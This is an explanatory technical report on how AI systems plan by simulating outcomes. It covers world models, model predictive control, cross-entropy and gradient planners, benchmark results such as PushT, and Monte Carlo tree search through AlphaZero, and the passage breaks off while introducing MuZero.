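# How AI systems plan by simulating outcomes, and how well it has worked

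## What planning by simulation means

An AI system plans by simulation when it predicts the outcome of each of its options and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. A chess program does this when it works through replies and counter-replies before it moves. So does a robot that runs several arm movements through a learned predictor and carries out the one that should leave a cup upright. Most of the research belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards, which also supplies the vocabulary.

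### A decision with a door in it

An agent, the system that makes the choices, is in a corridor with a coin within reach and a prize behind a door at the far end. It can take the coin, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task, or walk to the door. Walking gives 0 immediately, then 5 at the next step if the door is open or nothing if it is closed. The agent cannot see the door from where it stands.

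A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, with enough detail to predict what happens next. The three states that matter here are being in the corridor, at an open door, and at a closed door. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, and a *reward* is the number it receives afterward. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, "always take the coin" and "walk nine times out of ten" are both policies.

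Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs one number for the whole stream. That number is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a point onward, with later rewards shrunk:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Later rewards count more as γ approaches 1, and only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0. With γ = 0.9, taking the coin has a return of 1, walking to an open door has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and walking to a closed door has a return of 0.

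A *value function* estimates the expected return (the average over random outcomes) from a state, or from a state and an action, under a given policy. Standing at the open door has value 5 because one more step collects the prize, while standing at the closed door has value 0. The value of the corridor depends on the policy. It is 1 for an agent that always takes the coin.

The last ingredient is the *world model*, a predictor that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and usually the reward. In this problem it has a single uncertain entry, the chance p that walking leads to an open door. Planning then comes down to a look-ahead rule. For each action a available in state s, compute

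Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

and choose the action with the largest Q. The sum runs over every possible next state s′. P is the model's probability of landing there, R the reward on the way and V the value of being there. For the walk this gives

Q(corridor, walk) = p × (0 + 0.9 × 5) + (1 − p) × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 4.5p

and for the coin it gives 1. Walking is the better choice whenever p exceeds 1/4.5, or about 0.22.

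An agent that compares only immediate rewards takes the coin every time. If the door is open four times in five, the walk is worth 3.6, so an agent that simulates both outcomes and chooses the walk earns 2.6 more per visit on average.

The same calculation shows how a wrong model can mislead an agent. Suppose the door is really open half the time, so the walk is worth 2.25. An agent whose model puts p at 0.9 overestimates the walk's value by 1.8 but still makes the right choice. An agent whose model puts p at 0.2 has a smaller error, but it takes the coin and gets 1.25 less on average than it would by walking. The choice is correct as long as the estimate of p is on the same side of 0.22 as the true value. Near 0.22, a tiny error can change the decision, but the loss is small because the two options are worth nearly the same. If p is really 0.2 and the agent estimates 0.25, it wrongly chooses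 the walk and loses only 0.1 on average.

Real problems have far too many next states to sum over, and many steps instead of two. Planners often use a model that returns one possible next state at a time, sampled according to its probability, and average over many simulated runs. A run that feeds the model's predictions back into it, step after step, is a *rollout*. The *planning horizon* is the number of steps before the planner stops or uses a value function to estimate the value of the remaining steps. Averaging a limited number of runs introduces error even when the model is perfect. If the door is open 30% of the time, walking is worth 1.35 and is the right choice. But an agent that runs ten rollouts will find the door open in two or fewer of them about 38% of the time. Its average for walking is then 0.9 or less, so it takes the coin.

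### Where the model comes from, and when the agent uses it

A chess program doesn't have to learn its world model, because the rules determine exactly which position follows from each move. It still needs some assumption about which reply the opponent will pick. A planner in the corridor needs a similar assumption if a guard opens and shuts the door, because p is then a prediction about the guard.

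Outside games, the agent usually has to learn its model from experience. The simplest method estimates the probability of a next state by counting how many times it followed an action in a given state, then dividing by the number of times the agent tried that action there. An agent that has walked four times and found the door open once estimates p at 0.25, values the walk at 1.125 and walks again. If the door is closed this time, the estimate falls to 0.2, the value of the walk drops to 0.9 and the agent switches to the coin. It then collects no more data about the door, so unless it sometimes walks just to check, it keeps choosing the coin even if the door is actually open half the time. An estimate that is too high is more likely to be corrected, because the agent keeps walking and finding the door closed.

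*Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), distinguishes a model from ordinary experience by the fact that access to a model is reversible. A planner can return to the same state any number of times and try a different action from there. In the real environment, the agent has to continue from wherever its last action left it.

An agent can simulate when it has to make a decision or beforehand. With *decision-time planning*, it simulates on reaching the corridor, compares 4.5p with 1, acts, and usually discards the calculation. With *background planning*, it simulates between decisions to train a policy or a value function, which it then uses to act without simulating. A chess program with minutes per move has time to simulate at decision time, while a controller that must respond within milliseconds is generally better off with a policy trained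 beforehand. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes both uses in current robotics, with some world models used to train a policy and others to score candidate actions just before the robot picks one. Many systems combine the two kinds of planning.

*Model-free learning* uses no simulation. The agent walks to the real door many times, averages the returns and stores the result. If the door is open half the time, the stored number settles near 2.25, and the agent never needs to represent p. A model-free agent and one trained by background planning can look identical when choosing, since both rely on stored results. They differ in whether those results came from real or simulated experience.

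The labels in the literature do not match these distinctions exactly. Moerland and colleagues reserve "planning" for methods that store a solution only for the states around the current one, and use "reinforcement learning" for methods that store a policy or value function covering all states. They class AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, as model-based reinforcement learning with a known model, because it searches with the given rules and also learns a policy and a value function.

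### Two promised benefits

One reason to plan by simulation is that it should take fewer real trials. Trying things out on a physical robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, but an agent can query a model as often as its computing resources allow. In the door problem alone, simulation saves no trials, because estimating p takes as many walks as estimating 4.5p. It saves trials when many decisions depend on the same fact. If a hundred rooms lead to that door, an agent can use one estimate of p for all of them, whereas an agent that learns a separate value for each room has to try the walk from each.

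Moerland and colleagues call PILCO, a 2011 system by Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen, a breakthrough. PILCO learned a model that also estimated its own uncertainty. With less than 20 seconds of experience on real hardware, it solved cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. Cart-pole is a small problem, though, and Moerland and colleagues found that large data savings of this kind are real but not numerous. They suggest this is because uncertainty is hard to estimate reliably in models with many variables and because the methods need a lot of tuning. They also report that when data is plentiful, model-free methods generally perform better in the end than methods with a learned model. Methods with a known model can outperform model-free ones, which suggests that errors in the learned model are the cause.

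The other promised benefit is adapting to new goals without retraining. Suppose the prize behind the door drops from 5 to 2 and the agent is told. A decision-time planner recomputes the value of the walk as 0.9 × 2 × p, which is 0.9 when p = 0.5, and takes the coin, worth 1, on its next visit. The model-free agent still values the walk at 2.25, and keeps walking until enough trips with lower rewards have brought that estimate below 1. An agent that plans in the background is in between, because it has to retrain its policy but can do so in simulation.

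This works only if the model covers whatever the new goal depends on. Some systems train their models solely to predict the rewards and values of one task, and Moerland and colleagues warn that such models will probably miss aspects of the environment that matter for another task. A model also doesn't help much when the world itself changes. If somebody permanently locks the door, the planner's p and the model-free agent's 2.25 are both out of date, and both agents have to discover the change by walking.

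### Where the idea came from

Accounts of planning by simulation usually begin with *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), in which the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking has three steps: translating an outside process into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into the world. An engineer can therefore reject a weak bridge design without building it and sending a train over it. Craik supposed that an organism might carry a small-scale model "of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head, and use it to try out alternatives before choosing one.

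Planning involves choosing between actions as well as predicting outcomes. One of Craik's examples, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies and trace the level of the sea. This was prediction without planning, because nobody chooses the tides. His example of the liner *Queen Mary* is closer to planning, because its designers tested a scale model in a tank to compare hulls before building at full size. Craik also wrote that any working model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. In AI, the breakdowns that matter most are compounding error, where mistakes grow along a rollout, and model exploitation, where the planner favors actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good.

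Engineers and programmers also developed similar methods. Control engineers fit mathematical models to the recorded behavior of a machine or a plant, which they call system identification. In games, Moerland and colleagues trace the combination of look-ahead and learning back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, citing a 1967 paper. In 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna combined model learning, planning and acting in one reinforcement-learning system, which trains a policy partly on simulated experience.

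### What "world model" means now

Since then the term has spread well beyond planning. Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023) described the company's text-to-video system Gen-2 as a very early and limited form of general world model. By December 2026, makers of video generators, robots and game engines had all written the term into their technical plans, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (*世界模型*, "World Models", 2026). The term covers products that have little in common, such as two released in October 2026, Google DeepMind's Genie 4 and H-JEPA from AMI Labs, the company that Yann LeCun chairs. H-JEPA predicts compressed, abstract descriptions of a scene, and according to the newspaper it raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%.

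In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs sorts world models by what they output. Renderers output pixels for people to look at, simulators output the state of a world with consistent geometry and physics, and planners output actions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that one internal representation could produce all three, so sorting by output doesn't establish what the model is. That objection seems fair as a point about how to build these systems, but the output is what matters for planning because a planner can compare only outputs.

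The Shanghai team notes that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses track of things out of view or gets the effects of an intervention wrong. A model that produces poor images may still contain all the information a decision requires, just as Kelvin's machine predicted tides without looking like one. In the corridor example, a photorealistic video of the door opening helps the agent only if the door opens in the model's videos about as often as it does in reality, and a bare estimate of p would be more useful.

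The survey *World Models* (2026) recommends separating predictive world models, which forecast future states from actions to support decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and may offer no control. From here on, this report uses "world model" in the predictive sense, to mean a predictor, given or learned, that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and usually the reward. A video generator that doesn't take actions as input is not a world model in this sense. An interactive one such as Genie 3, which World Labs classes as a renderer, can qualify if it responds to the agent's actions and something else scores the frames it produces. World Labs uses "planner" for any system that outputs actions, including robot models that go straight from camera image to movement. Such a system is a policy in the sense defined above, and it plans only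 if it simulates outcomes before it acts.

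## Choosing actions by testing sequences in a model

The agent in the corridor could work out the value of both its options, but a robot arm has infinitely many. Each of its actions is a set of numbers that fix how far the hand moves and turns, and a useful movement takes many actions in a row. Planners for such problems usually test a sample of action sequences in a world model, carry out the start of the best one, and plan again. This method is called *model predictive control* (MPC), and control engineers were already using it for industrial processes in the 1970s.

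### The planning loop

An MPC planner starts from the latest observation and proposes action sequences, each H steps long, where H is the planning horizon. It runs each sequence through the world model and scores the resulting rollout. If the model predicts rewards, the score is the predicted return over those H steps. If the task is to reach a goal, the planner can instead minimize the distance between the last predicted state and the goal. The planner then carries out the first action, or first few actions, of the best sequence, discards the rest, observes the result and starts again.

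Discarding most of the plan and replanning limits the damage from prediction error. Suppose the model is off by 1 cm per step, always in the same direction. A robot that carries out 25 steps without checking its position ends up 25 cm from where the model predicted. If it checks every five steps, each new plan starts from the true position and the gap never exceeds 5 cm. But checking corrects only the start of each rollout, so if the model wrongly predicts that a gripper will pick up a cup from a certain angle, the planner can make the same mistake every time it replans.

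Replanning more often can also lower the success rate. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) ran a standard planner on PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher slides a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every block of actions, and 90% of the time when it carried out five blocks before replanning. The researchers describe a fault that would explain this. The score depends only on where the plan ends, so the plan only has to reach the goal by its last step. Each replanning moves that last step further into the future, so the agent keeps postponing its arrival as it approaches the goal.

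### Ways to search for a good sequence

The simplest search is *random shooting*, which samples sequences at random and keeps the best one. It works for short plans, but good sequences become harder to find by chance as plans get longer. If only a tenth of the possible actions at each step are good, a random five-step sequence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing only good actions, so 1,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including such a sequence.

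The *cross-entropy method* uses early samples to decide where to look next. It draws sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, keeps the best few, called elites, and refits the mean and spread of the distribution to them. Then it samples again. For example, take a cart at position 0 with a target at position 3. A plan is two pushes, and the model predicts that the cart ends up at their sum. The cost is the squared distance from the target. Both pushes start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first six samples might be these:

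| First push | Second push | Predicted position | Cost | Elite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.36 | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.56 | no |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.25 | no |
| 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 12.25 | no |
| −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 13.69 | no |

The mean of the two elites is a first push of 1.1 and a second of 0.9. That plan takes the cart to 2.0 and has a cost of 1, whereas the original mean of two zero pushes has a cost of 9. The new standard deviations are 0.1 for the first push and 0.5 for the second, and the next six samples come from this narrower distribution. With only two elites, the search almost stops exploring the first push after one round, which is why real planners use many more samples. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) drew 300 sequences per round, kept 30 and ran up to 30 rounds on PushT, for a total of up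 to 9,000 rollouts per plan.

Even then, the method can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and Maes and colleagues note that it gets harder to use as the number of action variables grows. Averaging the elites can also produce a bad plan. For example, if half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it.

*Gradient-based optimization* adjusts the plan using the slope of the predicted cost with respect to each action. Most learned world models are neural networks, so these slopes can be computed with calculus. When both pushes are zero, the cart's cost has a slope of −6 with respect to each. A downhill step of 0.1 times the slope raises both pushes to 0.6. The cart then reaches 1.2, and the cost falls from 9 to 3.24 after one rollout and one backward pass. This search can also get stuck, because the slope only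 describes how the cost changes near the current plan.

In experiments, neither the cross-entropy method nor gradient descent is consistently better. *DINO-WM* (2024) reports better results with the cross-entropy method. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, compared the two on the LeWorldModel predictor. On TwoRoom, where an agent has to go through a doorway, the gradient method scored 95% and the cross-entropy method 84%. On a strict version of Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to match a target pose, the gradient method scored 66% and the cross-entropy method 80%.

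### PETS and what the model doesn't know

In 2011, PILCO learned the cart-pole task from seconds of data using a model that estimates its own uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach to neural networks and harder tasks. Its method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), separates two sources of uncertainty about an outcome.

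A model's predictions can be uncertain because the world is random or because the model has been trained on too little data. If a door opens at random half the time, an agent that has tried it a thousand times still can't tell whether it will open next time. An agent that has tried a different door only a few times might also estimate a 0.5 chance that it opens, when in fact it nearly always does. More data would correct the second agent's estimate but wouldn't help the first agent predict the next try.

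PETS represents noise by having each network output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single prediction. It represents ignorance by training several networks, an *ensemble*, which tend to disagree more when they have less data. After a few tries, five networks might estimate p at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but after a thousand tries they would all estimate it near 0.5.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds on PETS, describes how the PETS planner evaluates each candidate sequence. The planner draws many samples, called particles, from the predicted distribution over the next state. It feeds each particle back into the model to get a distribution over the following state, and repeats this until it reaches the horizon. It then averages the predicted rewards over the particles. If one network of five wrongly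 predicts a huge reward, its prediction counts for only a fifth of the average. This matters because a planner that compares thousands of sequences tends to pick the ones the model overrates.

On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two widely used model-free methods. On several tasks PETS also matched the final performance of model-free methods, which earlier model-based methods had often failed to do. These tasks gave the planner exact measurements, such as joint angles, and planning from camera images required other methods.

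### Extending a short horizon with a value function

A short horizon keeps prediction errors small, but the planner can't see past it. Suppose a prize of 5 lies ten steps down a corridor and the planner looks three steps ahead. Every rollout scores 0, so walking forward looks no better than standing still. A learned value function solves this by estimating what the final state is worth:

J = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V(ŝ_H)

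The hats mark predictions. With γ = 0.9, a state seven steps from the prize is worth 5 × 0.9⁶, or about 2.66. Moving forward three steps therefore scores 0.9³ × 2.66 = 1.94. Standing still for three steps leaves the agent ten steps away and scores 1.41, so the planner chooses to move forward.

TD-MPC2 is the best-known planner of this kind. An encoder compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and the world model predicts the next latent state rather than an image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a simplified training objective in which the model has to predict the reward, the value of each state and action, and the encoding of the next observation. The latent state therefore only has to carry information that matters for control.

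*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) outperformed earlier model-free and model-based methods across 104 simulated control tasks without retuning for each task. The researchers also trained one agent with 317 million parameters to do 80 tasks with different bodies and action spaces. The survey ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, and lists reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

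Using the value function replaces errors in distant predictions with errors in V. It also makes the model depend on the rewards used in training. TD-MPC2 failed every trial on four tasks, including PushT, when the DINO-WM team trained it without rewards.

### Planning toward a picture of the goal

DINO-WM does without rewards by taking its goal as a picture. A pretrained image network called DINOv2, which stays fixed, turns each camera image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. The world model learns from recorded trajectories how those features change with each action. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the finished task as z_g and searches for the actions that minimize

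C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

which is the squared distance between the features predicted at the end of the rollout and the features of the goal. A new task needs only a new picture.

With the cross-entropy method, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of PushT trials. DreamerV3, a leading method that normally trains a policy on simulated experience, succeeded in 30% when the researchers trained its model without rewards and planned with it in the same way. Much of DINO-WM's advantage came from spatial detail. Its success rate fell to 44% when the researchers replaced the grid with a single vector per image. Even with the grid, DINO-WM succeeded in only 34% of trials when the block had a shape that wasn't in the training data.

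Yann LeCun, a co-author of both DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, has argued since 2022 that AI agents in general should work this way. In his proposed architecture, as *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes it, a world model predicts the results of candidate actions, a separate cost module scores them, and an MPC planner carries out the first step of the plan with the best score. Because only the cost module contains the goal, one world model should serve many tasks, including new ones, without retraining. LeCun also wants the model to predict abstract features instead of pixels, in what he calls a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), so that it can ignore details that don't matter. But those features could leave out something the task depends on.

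*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, tested the idea on real robots. The researchers trained an encoder on 22 million videos and images, froze it, and then trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, without rewards or labels for success or failure. They ran it on arms of the same type in two labs that weren't in the data, with ten trials per task in each lab. The planner reached the target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and never grasped the box. It picked up and placed the cup in 15% and the box in 10%.

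Planning was slow, taking 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. Cosmos, a video generator that the researchers adapted to respond to robot actions, took 4 minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. This comparison supports LeCun's preference for predicting features rather than pixels, at least for planners that need many rollouts.

The pick-and-place figures overstate what the planner could do on its own, though, because the researchers in effect did the long-range planning. They gave the planner intermediate pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, and switched between goals after a set number of steps. In the timed comparison, the planner looked only one step ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

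The newest robot results were obtained without intermediate pictures. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 12 types of robot. With a single picture of the final state as its goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and completed a pick-and-place in 27%. Planning several steps ahead took several seconds on multiple graphics cards. They also ran π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a text instruction directly into movements. It completed 53% of the pick-and-place trials but only 5% of the grasps and none of the lifts. The comparison is loose because π0.5 got its goals as text and had extra training on data from the same robot setup.

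Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. The researchers also had to train explicitly for long predictions. When training covered only two-step rollouts, bigger models weren't reliably better at reaching around an obstacle in simulation. When the final phase of training used ten-step rollouts, performance rose steadily with computing power.

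Changing what the model predicts can help too. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organizes its predictions around objects instead of image patches. On a simulated robot arm, it reached a success rate of 86%, compared with 35% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2.

LeWorldModel, by contrast, is small, with 15 million parameters, and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Unlike DINO-WM, it learns its encoder and predictor together, so the encoder could learn to map every image to the same point, which would make predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second training term that forces the encodings to spread out. Each image becomes a single vector of 192 numbers, so a full plan takes under a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) reports a re-run in which LeWorldModel, planning with the cross-entropy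 method, solved 88% of PushT trials, 85% of TwoRoom, 75% of Reacher and 62% of Cube, in which an arm moves a cube. All four are simulations with goals a short way off, and Maes and colleagues say that planning is still limited to short horizons.

All these systems, including RoboJEPA, score a plan by how close its features come to the goal's features, but this distance can be a poor measure even when predictions are accurate. Sommer and Schilling prove this by rescaling a feature. If the current state is at (0, 0), goal A at (1, 0) and goal B at (0, 2), A is closer. Multiplying the first feature by 10 in both the encoder and the predictor leaves every prediction as accurate as before, but it moves A to (10, 0), so B becomes closer. In practice, this matters in TwoRoom, where a point just behind a wall can look close but take a long detour to reach. With goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy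 method on LeWorldModel succeeded 13% of the time using feature distance and 73% using a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. On Reacher, where feature distance works well, the same switch lowered success from 99% to 88%.

### Learning how to plan

The cross-entropy method evaluates thousands of rollouts for each decision but doesn't learn from them to make later decisions faster. In 2026 several groups trained neural networks to do the search instead.

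LePlanner works on top of a frozen LeWorldModel. Its network proposes a plan of five action blocks, runs it through the world model, and receives the predicted states and their remaining distances from the goal. It uses these to correct the whole plan, and makes three such corrections. This takes four rollouts of five steps, or 20 predicted transitions, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method.

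Its training objective also deals with postponed arrival. Each training goal is a state that a recorded trajectory really did reach, q steps later. If d_j is the predicted distance from the goal after step j, the loss is

L = d_q + λ × (average of d_j over the steps after q)

The first term rewards arriving on time, the second rewards staying there, and λ sets the balance between them. A penalty also discourages actions unlike those in the data, for which the model's predictions are least reliable. LePlanner solved 94% of PushT trials when it replanned after every block and 88% when it carried out five blocks before replanning, so it no longer depends on infrequent replanning. It solved every TwoRoom and Reacher trial and up to 92% of Cube trials, and ran 3 to 49 times faster than the cross-entropy method.

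RP1, the planner that Sommer and Schilling trained, receives less information. In each round, its network gets the current plan, the estimated number of steps left at the end of the plan, and the slope of that estimate with respect to each action. The network learns from these how to change the plan. RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision, while the cross-entropy method uses 9,000. RP1 planned 13 times faster when running alone and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared a graphics card.

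RP1 solved 93% of Cube trials with goals 25 steps away, compared with 74% for the cross-entropy method using feature distance. But Sommer and Schilling also found that 56% of trials succeed when the arm does nothing. Of the trials that required action, RP1 solved about 83% and the cross-entropy method about 41%. Cube results that omit the do-nothing baseline make weak planners look better than they are. RP1 has to be retrained for every new world model and goal distance, and some of its failures came from grasps that missed the cube even though the model had predicted success.

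Results from other new planners also show that much of the failure on these benchmarks was due to the planner and its scoring, not the world model. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* kept LeWorldModel frozen, changed the planner and the way it reads the final state, and raised average success on the four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. *LeFlow* (2026), which proposes a path of future states and then works out the actions, kept its main advantage over iterative search when its developers moved it from LeWorldModel to DINO-WM.

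An independent test in October 2026 produced the most lopsided result. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) compared four planners on the same 16 PushT scenes. LePlanner solved all 16 in under 6 seconds of total computing time. Chen's own small learned planner solved 8, and a gradient method solved 7. An adapted version of the cross-entropy method solved only 2 and took 49 seconds of computing time. That score is probably a poor guide to the method in general, because Chen used a smaller search than the published LeWorldModel planner and replanned after every five commands, close to the setup in which Bansal and colleagues measured 34%. Chen also couldn't rule out that the scenes were in the data used to train the public models.

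In a separate experiment, Chen varied the number of optimization steps used for a single decision. The planner carried out the first ten commands in eight new scenes with each of two closely related world models, giving 16 cases. It then made the next decision with 4, 8 or 12 steps, and every later one with 8. Successes fell as the number of steps rose, from 9 of the 16 cases to 8 and then 7.

All of the change came from one of the eight scenes. With one of the models, the plan after 4 steps had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while the plan after 8 steps had a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. PushT counts a trial as solved only if both the pusher and the block end up in the right place, as *Search or Scoring?* (2026) explains. In the failed run that Chen illustrates, the block's angle was acceptable but the combined position error was too large. The result is plausible, because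 a planner that optimizes harder against a flawed model can easily do worse in reality. But it rests on a single scene in one simulated task, and Chen says it can't show whether the predictions, the distance measure or later decisions caused the failure.

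## Tree search with known and learned rules

A chess program searches a tree in which each position branches into those reachable by one legal move. The fixed action sequences that an MPC planner tests are of little use in chess, because the best second move depends on how the opponent answers the first. The full tree is far too large to examine, so *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds only part of it, adding one position at a time where the results so far look promising.

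DeepMind combined this search with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). All three programs have the rules built in, so their world model is exact.

### How the search decides where to look

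AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a policy prior, which is a probability for each move, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the search stores the prior P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and Q(s, a), the average value of the positions it has reached through that move. One pass through the tree, called a simulation, has four steps:

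1. *Selection.* Start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest score until the path leaves the tree.
2. *Expansion.* Add the new position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. *Evaluation.* Run the network on the new position to get its value and the priors for its branches.
4. *Backup.* Go back along the path, adding 1 to each visit count and averaging the new value into each Q. The value changes sign at every level, because a good position for one player is bad for the other, so the search assumes that the opponent plays well too.

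Earlier Go programs evaluated a new position by playing the game out to the end with fast, simple moves. AlphaGo used both these playouts and a value network, while AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions with its network alone.

The selection score, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues define it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, is

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

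The sum covers the visits to every move b from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. This bonus shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly when it visits other moves.

Suppose a position has two moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2, and c is 1. The search has visited each move once and got values of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. The bonus for A is then 0.8 × √2 / 2, or 0.57, and the next three selections go like this:

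| Selection | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.57 = 0.67 | 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64 | A | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.05 + 0.46 = 0.51 | 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67 | B | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.05 + 0.53 = 0.58 | 0.40 + 0.13 = 0.53 | A | −0.1 |

The search tries A first because of its prior, even though B has the better average. After these three simulations, the averages are 0 for A and 0.4 for B. If they stay there, A will have received about 18 of the first 100 visits and B about 82, even though A had the higher prior. By 1,600 visits, the number of simulations AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training, A's share will have fallen to about 5%.

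After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead chooses each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probability proportional to visits, and adds noise to the priors at the current position so that it sometimes explores moves the network gives a low probability.

### Training the network on the search

The visit counts are also a lesson for the network. In the example, the network preferred A, but looking further ahead showed that B was better. AlphaGo Zero records the share of visits that each move received, π = (0.18, 0.82), and trains the network to output those probabilities the next time it meets a similar position. It also records the final result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as the target for the value. The loss for one position is

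L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

where p is the network's policy and the last term keeps its weights θ small. With the original prior of (0.8, 0.2), the middle term is 1.36. It falls to its minimum of 0.47 when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. If the network rated the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64.

After training, the next search starts with better priors and more accurate values, so its visit counts become better training targets. This process requires no human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network with the same design to predict human players' moves. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but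 the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

Search during play added 2,130 Elo points to the rating of a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days. The full program was rated 5,185 with five seconds per move, while the same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, and a 2,130-point lead, taken literally, means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which searched with 176 graphics cards. The network had therefore learned much of what search discovered in training.

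### One method for three games

AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of exploration noise. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports matches of 100 games with one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the champion chess program Stockfish. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion shogi program Elmo. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

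Stockfish and Elmo used alpha-beta search and scored positions with formulas that people had designed and tuned. Their search skipped only lines that were provably irrelevant or that hand-written rules marked as unpromising. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, and AlphaZero examined 80,000. AlphaZero more than made up for the difference in speed because a good prior let its search ignore most moves.

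Leela Chess Zero, an open reproduction of AlphaZero, won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019, and the leading conventional engines soon replaced their hand-written evaluations with neural networks. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) treats AlphaZero as a remarkable case of one design learning several games from scratch, but notes that the knowledge doesn't transfer between games. A network trained for shogi can't play Go well, so each game needs its own.

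### MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero needs a simulator that gives the exact result of any move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, replaces it with a learned model made of three functions:

- The representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
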